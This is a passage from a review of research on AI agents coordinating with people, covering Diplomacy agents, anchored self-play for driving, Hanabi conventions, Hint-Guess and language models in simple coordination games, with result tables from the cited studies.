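| BRBot | Clones as training opponents | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

Diplodocus-High leads DORA by 14 percentage points, or about 2.8 standard errors if the games are independent. It leads BRBot, a best response to the clone, by only 4 points, or 0.7 standard errors. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that the tournament does not clearly separate Diplodocus from BRBot or prove that Diplodocus outplays the best people.

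DORA did about as well as an average participant. The scores in a game add up to 100%, so the people in its games averaged about 14.5%, slightly more than DORA. That is a poor result for a training method that had beaten top players in the two-player game.

Three expert players also reviewed games by each agent without knowing which agent was playing, and all of them criticized DORA's cooperation. One wrote that it misjudged what people were likely to do and didn't allow for vindictiveness. Another noticed that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. DORA had trained only against copies of itself, which would have taught it little about how people hold grudges.

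One expert said BRBot constantly offered to work with every other player, which made the offers meaningless, and another complained of nonsensical support orders. The clones it trained with may have rewarded such offers more than people do, but nobody has tested this. All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as both the strongest agent and the one they would most like to cooperate with. They disagreed about which version, and one rated Diplodocus-Low as very weak.

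The benefit seems to depend on keeping the anchor to human play throughout training, not just starting from human play. The researchers also trained DNVI, an agent whose networks first learned from human games but had no anchor afterwards. It became worse at predicting human moves as training went on. In a population of mostly human-trained agents, it averaged 15%, compared with 13% for DORA and 28% to 29% for the two versions of Diplodocus.

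This is stronger evidence for human data than any of the Hanabi trials, since DORA and Diplodocus have the same network design and similar training. However, DORA has no protection against private conventions, so the tournament shows that anchored self-play did better with people than ordinary self-play, but not how it compares with a method such as Other-Play or OBL. Bakhtin and colleagues write that such methods had succeeded only in simpler settings and were not yet competitive with people in large games.

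Cicero, which Meta's Diplomacy team presented in *Science* in 2022, extended anchored planning to games with conversation. It used a form of piKL to predict the other players' orders and choose its own, with an anchor that took their messages into account. The planned orders then guided a language model that wrote Cicero's messages. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero had an average score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. The result doesn't isolate the effect of the anchor, because Cicero also learned English from human data and would almost certainly not have learned it through self-play alone.

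### Anchored self-play on the road

Drivers have conventions too, such as which side of the road to use. Self-play agents have no reason to prefer one side unless the reward or the map favors it. They can also learn to drive very close to each other, because each has trained with partners that react exactly as it would.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested whether 30 minutes of driving recordings from Waymo's self-driving cars would help. Agents earned one point for reaching their destination, and a car that crashed or left the road was removed from the scene. The researchers left road rules and safe distances out of the reward so that these would have to come from the anchor. The table shows results in 10,000 scenes that the agents had not trained on.

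| Agent | Collisions with copies of itself | Collisions with logged drivers | Destinations reached with logged drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |
| Human clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |

Logged drivers are recordings of human driving that the simulator replays. The self-play agent collided three times as often with them as with copies of itself. The anchored agent collided with logged drivers about as often as the clone did but reached its destination far more often. After watching 50 scenes, the researchers attributed the anchored agent's advantage over self-play to keeping a greater distance and driving more like the people in the logs.

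### Rewards and road rules in place of human data

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) reports that a policy learned to drive naturally without any human data. The researchers, at Apple, built a simulator called Gigaflow and used it to train one policy for cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians over 1.6 billion simulated km. The policy beat the best specialized agents on three driving benchmarks.

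They describe the reward as minimal, but it encourages agents not only to reach a destination but also to avoid collisions and stay centered and aligned in their lane. It also penalizes them for running red lights or stop signs and for accelerating too sharply. These terms provide part of the guidance that human data provides elsewhere. Lane alignment, together with the map, determines which side of the road agents drive on, and the penalties at lights and signs help settle who goes first. Many driving conventions are written laws, so a designer can put them into a reward without recording any drivers. Hu and Sadigh did something similar in Hanabi when they gave agents a written instruction about hints.

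Gigaflow also gives each road user its own random weights on these terms and hides those weights from the others. Some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few will drive against traffic. So an agent can't assume that others will behave as it does, which probably makes fragile private conventions less useful.

Rewards can fail, however, if they don't describe good driving precisely enough. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) used Gigaflow's ideas to train agents on a map of Tartu, Estonia. The agents almost always turned from the correct lane and crossed intersections without collisions in specially constructed scenes. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited the reward at traffic lights and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. They did worse than Gigaflow on the two benchmarks the studies shared. The researchers consider the scale of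 training a remaining challenge, so these results don't show that the approach itself is at fault.

Unwritten habits are harder to put into a reward, such as how large a gap to leave or how quickly to approach a junction. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, criticize Gigaflow for needing nine separately tuned reward terms. They returned to a simple reward, +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and varied the amount of human data behind the anchor. These are their results with logged drivers in 10,000 new scenes:

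| Human driving data | All collisions | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 3.9% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 2.0% | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 1.6% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 1.4% | 0.8% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds, and more data added little. The overall benefit is smaller because the anchored agents left the road about twice as often. The total failure rate, which is the sum of the last two columns, fell from about 2.7% without human data to 2.1% with 30 minutes of it. The anchored agents may copy some of the clone's mistakes, since Cornelisse and Vinitsky also found that a stronger anchor made cars leave the road more often.

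The anchored agents' remaining collisions were much less severe. The impact changed the car's speed by more than 15 mph in 23.3% of the self-play agent's at-fault collisions and in only 2.0% of an anchored agent's. Anchored agents took about 6.4 seconds to finish a scene, compared with 3.8 seconds for self-play. Reinforcement learning usually gives later rewards less weight, so agents learn to hurry, whereas most people just want to arrive on time.

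Too little training may explain part of what seemed in 2024 to be an effect of missing human data. Agents trained by ordinary self-play had a collision rate with logged drivers of 27.3% in the earlier study and 2.7% in the later one, which used 20 billion steps of experience instead of about 140 million. The comparison is rough because the later study also penalized collisions, used a different simulator, and always had the agent control the car that had made the recording.

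Neither study compares an anchor with Gigaflow's rewards under the same conditions. In the 2026 study, the agents without human data had only the simple reward, so the results show that a little human data can improve on that reward, but they don't show that human data works better than a carefully designed reward.

Researchers continue to pursue both approaches. *SPACeR* (2025) anchors self-play to a large model of human driving, on the grounds that people may find agents that only maximize rewards unpredictable. *SHRED* (2026) uses no recorded driving and gives cars, pedestrians and cyclists different rewards and goals. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) falls between the two. It adapts a driving agent to a new city through self-play on the city's map, without recordings from that city. Cornelisse and colleagues classify it as an anchored method. Some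 human habits may therefore carry over from one city to another, while the map provides the local layout.

### Logged drivers and people who respond

A logged driver follows the same path whatever the agent does. If the agent cuts in, a real driver would probably brake, but the logged car drives straight into it. Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of these cases. Logs can also hide problems, because a real driver might hesitate, become annoyed or misread what the agent is about to do. Logs therefore test whether the agent can fit in with people, but not whether people can understand the agent. In the pet game, this would be like testing Bob's guesses without testing Alice's signals.

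An agent can also adapt to partners who never react. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents directly with the logs. These agents caused collisions in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes with logged drivers, a lower rate than that of any agent in the table. When all the cars used the same policy, the collision rate rose to between 0.8% and 1.2%.

In Gigaflow's benchmarks, hand-written programs controlled the other cars, although its researchers describe the policy as driving among recorded human drivers. In the benchmark based on Waymo's recordings, the other cars followed the paths of real drivers, but a formula for keeping a safe distance controlled their speed. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged that it could have avoided only five of these collisions. Their figure of 17.5 years of driving between incidents comes from self-play simulations,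 in which every road user followed the same policy with settings that favored safety. Self-play results have been a poor guide to performance with people in both Hanabi and Diplomacy.

The driving studies therefore have no equivalent of the Diplomacy tournament, where people could retaliate against DORA or decide to work with Diplodocus. Cornelisse and Vinitsky write that only real-world driving can truly show whether an agent is compatible with human drivers. As a safer step, they suggest using virtual reality to put people in the same simulation as the agent, so that people could brake for it or misjudge what it will do.

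## Can anything replace recorded human games?

The argument for human data is that people use some arbitrary conventions, which an agent can't work out from the rules of the game. The agent has to know these conventions to play well with people, so it needs information about people. Recorded games are the usual source of this information in Hanabi, Diplomacy and driving, but the argument doesn't rule out other sources.

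### How much of the argument holds

Online Hanabi records are strong evidence that experienced players use conventions. The evidence for other people is weaker, since *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* describes its measurements as covering taught play.

Some conventions are more arbitrary than others. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) gives two examples of conventions, hinting at playable cards rather than unplayable ones and discarding unidentified cards from oldest to newest. The first is less arbitrary because a helpful player would hint at playable cards even without a convention, and a partner who expects help can work out what the hint means, much as OBL does from level 2.

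The discarding rule is harder to derive. One reason to discard the oldest card without a hint is that teammates have had more chances to protect it, so it is probably less valuable. But *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a convention of discarding the newest card without a hint. Either order makes discards predictable, as long as both players use the same one. Reasoning alone could not recover an agreement like the one mentioned in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners* (2020), where a hint of a chosen color means that the card in a chosen slot is playable.

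A sensible convention can still be partly arbitrary. Hu and Sadigh describe a common strategy in which color hints mean "play this" and rank hints mean "keep this", but swapping the two would be equally reasonable. OBL's higher levels tend to use color as the signal to play, as hanab.live players do. Other-Play runs usually settle on rank instead, so OBL's agreement with people on this point could be partly luck.

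The weakest step is the claim that an agent must know people's conventions to play well with them. According to Bard and colleagues, people can play Hanabi very well without agreeing on conventions beforehand. OBL level 4, which used no human data, also came within 1.7 points of the average score of the 2025 human proxies as a team.

One reason may be that conventions can stand in for one another, so a team can drop one with little effect if others do the same job. Fukushima and Puphal stopped two level-5 agents from making the eight kinds of play that contributed most to level 5's convention gap. The losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84. Blocking the largest kind, which made up 12.6% of plays, lowered the score by 0.39 points, but blocking equally many plays at random lowered it by 0.27.

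That experiment used two agents that still shared all their other conventions, so it did not test the misreadings that can make a mixed team lose a life. The evidence therefore supports a weaker claim than the original argument, namely that knowing people's conventions helps by an amount that depends on the game and the partner.

### Hints that resemble their meaning

Conventions matter most when the rules let players convey very little literally. *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2022) introduces a game called Hint-Guess, in which hints have no literal content. A hinter and a guesser each hold five cards, and both can see both hands. Each card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. Only the hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target. The hinter shows one of their own cards, the guesser picks a card from their own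 hand, and the team scores 1 if that card matches the target.

Since the hinter may show any card for any target, a grounded guesser learns nothing from the card shown. Its best strategy is to pick the most common card in its own hand, which scores 0.37 on average. People average about 0.75 because they look for a resemblance between the hint and the target.

They can also reason about what the hinter didn't show. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. If the hinter shows 3C, the guesser can work out that the target is 2A, even though 3C and 2A have nothing in common, because the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

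An ordinary network takes in the visible cards and returns a value for each action on a fixed list. Nothing in its design connects the action "show 2B" with a 2B on the table. Ma and colleagues therefore describe each possible action by its number and letter, just like the cards, and feed it into the network alongside them. For visible cards O₁ to Oₙ and a possible action Aₖ, the value is

Q(Aₖ) = MLP(Mean(Attention(O₁, …, Oₙ, Aₖ))).

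Attention compares the items with one another, and the MLP, a small standard network, turns the averaged result into a single number. This design makes "choose the matching card" easier to learn than an arbitrary code. The agents learned by ordinary self-play, without human data.

| Agent | With its own training partner | With other training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.85 | 0.27 |
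| OBL level 1 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Other-Play | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Action features, all runs | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Action features, runs that match similar cards | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Action features, runs that match dissimilar cards | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Random guessing scores 0.28, so OBL didn't learn to pick its most common card. Better training could have raised its score to at most 0.37.

The runs with action features split into two groups. Some match cards that look alike, and others match cards with as little in common as possible. Agents paired across groups score almost zero, and the overall average of 0.37 is about what an even split would produce. The design therefore reduces many private codes to two, but it doesn't determine which of the two a run learns.

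Ma and colleagues made that choice themselves when they tested only agents from the "similar" group with people. The choice relies on information about people, though very little. Watching a person give a few hints would probably be enough to tell which group to use.

In the test, 10 students each gave hints in 15 games. Other students and the agents then guessed from those hints. Nobody learned whether a guess was right, so the players couldn't adapt to one another. Human guessers averaged 0.75 and the agents 0.77, a difference of about three games in 150. The agents chose the same card as the human guesser 80.7% of the time. An ordinary network did only slightly better than chance.

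But the agents only guessed, so the test doesn't show whether people would understand their hints. People also didn't play a second version of the game, in which each card has only a number from 0 to 19. In that version, the agents in the "similar" group sort both hands and match cards by position. If the hinter holds 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser holds 2, 3 and 4, the agents pair the hinter's 2 with the guesser's 3, whereas a person might well pair the two 2s.

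Ma and colleagues suggest trying the design in Hanabi, but resemblance may help less there. A green hint resembles a green card, but the hint already literally means that the card is green, and it doesn't resemble playing the card any more than keeping it.

### A written instruction

A plain-language instruction can settle this kind of choice. Hu and Sadigh wrote one for the color strategy and one for the rank strategy, then used a language model, GPT-3.5, to turn each into an anchor. The color instruction was for the agent to play the cards whose color its partner had named, and to consider giving a color hint if the partner made any other move.

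For each combination of the partner's last move and a possible reply, the researchers gave GPT-3.5 the instruction and asked whether the agent should make that reply. They recorded 1 if "yes" was the more likely answer and 0 otherwise. The anchor gave each reply a probability proportional to exp(β × answer), where β sets how strongly the answer affects the probability. In the anchored form of Q-learning, an approved reply therefore gets a fixed bonus of λβ points over a rejected one.

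GPT-3.5 supplied only that bonus, without access to the cards or the rules. Reinforcement learning determined when a move was worth making. The researchers calculated all the answers before training and spent about $200 on GPT in total, including further experiments.

Either instruction produced a strong agent. In self-play, the color agents averaged 23.78 points and the rank agents 23.92, compared with 23.96 for agents without an anchor. Agents from different runs with the same instruction also played well together, averaging about 23.8. Neither convention is clearly better, so designers can use the instruction to choose one with almost no loss in score.

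The anchor has to be in place during training, though. When Hu and Sadigh added it to a finished agent, the agent scored lower when playing with itself and hardly improved with partners that had trained on the instruction. So a person couldn't explain a preferred convention to a finished agent.

The gain of about 11 points in their trial with people came from showing participants the instruction, so the person learned about the agent instead of the agent learning about the person. This is a practical way to avoid collecting human games, but it gives up on zero-shot coordination. It is also unclear how much the anchor mattered, because nobody in the trial received a description of the unanchored agent's habits. Such a description might also have helped, although that agent's mixture of color and rank signals would have been harder to explain.

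### Conventions written by hand

A designer who knows a convention can also program it directly. Bredell and colleagues did this in *Augmenting the Action Space with Conventions to Improve Multi-Agent Cooperation in Hanabi* (2025) by adding conventions to the action space, the list of moves from which an agent chooses. An ordinary list contains moves such as "point out the green cards", and training determines what they mean. If the list also contained "use a color hint to ask for a play", the agent would still have to learn when to make that move, but its meaning would be fixed from the start.

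Researchers have also built conventions into other parts of an agent. *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi* (2019) gave a search program the rule that hints should point to cards that are playable now. A similar rule for cards that are safe to discard did not improve the program's scores. The work on targeted intervention steers only one agent in a pair towards a convention, such as giving priority to hints that protect 5s, and tests whether this helps the team.

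The best evidence from games with people comes from older hand-written agents. People preferred SmartBot, which uses human conventions, to Other-Play. People also made fewer failed plays with the agents Full and Intentional than with Outer.

This is difficult because conventions interact. Hu and Sadigh give the example of a partner who holds the last red 3 before it is playable. A hint of "red" or "3" could protect the card, but either hint may also apply to another card in the hand, and the partner could take the hint as a signal to play. A designer needs a rule to decide which meaning takes priority, and then more rules for the exceptions.

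The designer also has to decide whose conventions to write down. The human experts in the piKL3 trial did well with one another but badly with beginners, and a program that followed their conventions could also do badly with beginners.

### Language models as players

Large language models learn from vast amounts of human writing, so they might know some conventions without any game records or hand-written rules. In the 2025 Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge, the language model DeepSeek-R1 played 100 two-player games with the human proxies and averaged 5.43 points. When Dizdarević and colleagues added the H-Group conventions to its prompt, its average rose to 9.91. OBL scored more than twice that without a written description of the conventions.

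DeepSeek-R1 is an old model now, and its score depends heavily on the test. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it averaged 14.2 points in two-player games with a copy of itself, under partial scoring.

Ramesh and colleagues tested 17 models at Hanabi in teams of two to five, with 10 games for each team size. The best averaged about 15 to 18 points when a program listed every identity that each card could still have. When four of the strongest models had to keep track of this themselves, their averages fell by 2.7 points overall. Some of their weakness at Hanabi therefore comes from poor memory and deduction, which better knowledge of conventions wouldn't fix.

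The same study put one copy of Grok 3 Mini into teams where every other player was o4-mini, a weaker model. The mixed teams scored between the two models' averages, with no sign of the collapse seen when self-play agents play with strangers. The models may have picked up similar conventions from human text, or they may rely less on conventions. The study tested only one pair of models, so it can't show which explanation is right.

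Newer models can still fail badly in much simpler games. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, gave language models the pet game and told them to aim for a high score with independent partners. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro switched on the light to mean "cat", and GPT-5.2 took it to mean "dog". In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 called its own code the natural one. Showing the pet would have guaranteed 5 points, but several newer models rarely did so unless they spent more effort on reasoning:

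| Model playing Alice | Shows the pet, low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More capable models aren't necessarily more careful partners. GPT-5.2 showed the pet about 75% of the time, far more often than the newer GPT-5.6 Sol, and some much smaller models almost always showed it.

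Hayler and colleagues then added a short instruction to the prompt, telling the model to avoid any signal that an equivalent signal could replace. With this instruction, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast showed the pet every time and always earned 5 points with copies of themselves. The instruction describes, in ordinary language, something close to grounded play, and it contains nothing about how people play.

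It also has the same drawback as grounded play. In a ten-round version of the game, Alice presses one of two buttons, each of which shows Bob one of two signals. Neither player knows which button produces which signal, so they can't rely on a code from outside the game. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 82.0 points and GPT-5.2 averaged 77.0, well above the 50 available from revealing the answer every round. With the added text, both averages fell to about 50. Hayler and colleagues expect that OBL would have the same problem.

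The models started without a shared code and built one as they played. An agent that can learn from its current partner in this way needs less data about people in general. But the partners were copies of the same model, and a person may be slower to settle on a code or less willing to risk early mistakes.

Hint-Guess shows more directly what human text can supply. Language models that chose their moves one at a time matched the human scores from Ma and colleagues' study and used the same strategies as people. Unlike the agents with action features, these models didn't need a researcher to choose between "similar" and "dissimilar". But the programs that models wrote to play the game did poorly and often relied on arbitrary codes, such as alphabetical order.

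In a small version of Hanabi, most failures came from mismatched assumptions about conventions. Often, the model receiving a hint assumed the "Good Touch Principle", a human convention that every hinted card will eventually be played, while the model giving the hint did not. A model that knows a human convention can therefore still fail if it can't tell whether its partner is using it.

If a language model became an excellent Hanabi partner, that wouldn't show that grounding alone is enough, because the model would have learned from human writing, quite possibly including guides to Hanabi conventions. That writing is human data in another form. The advantage would be practical, since nobody would have to collect game records for each new task. It would shrink in a newly invented game, where no one has written down conventions and the model could rely only on general human habits, such as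 matching like with like.
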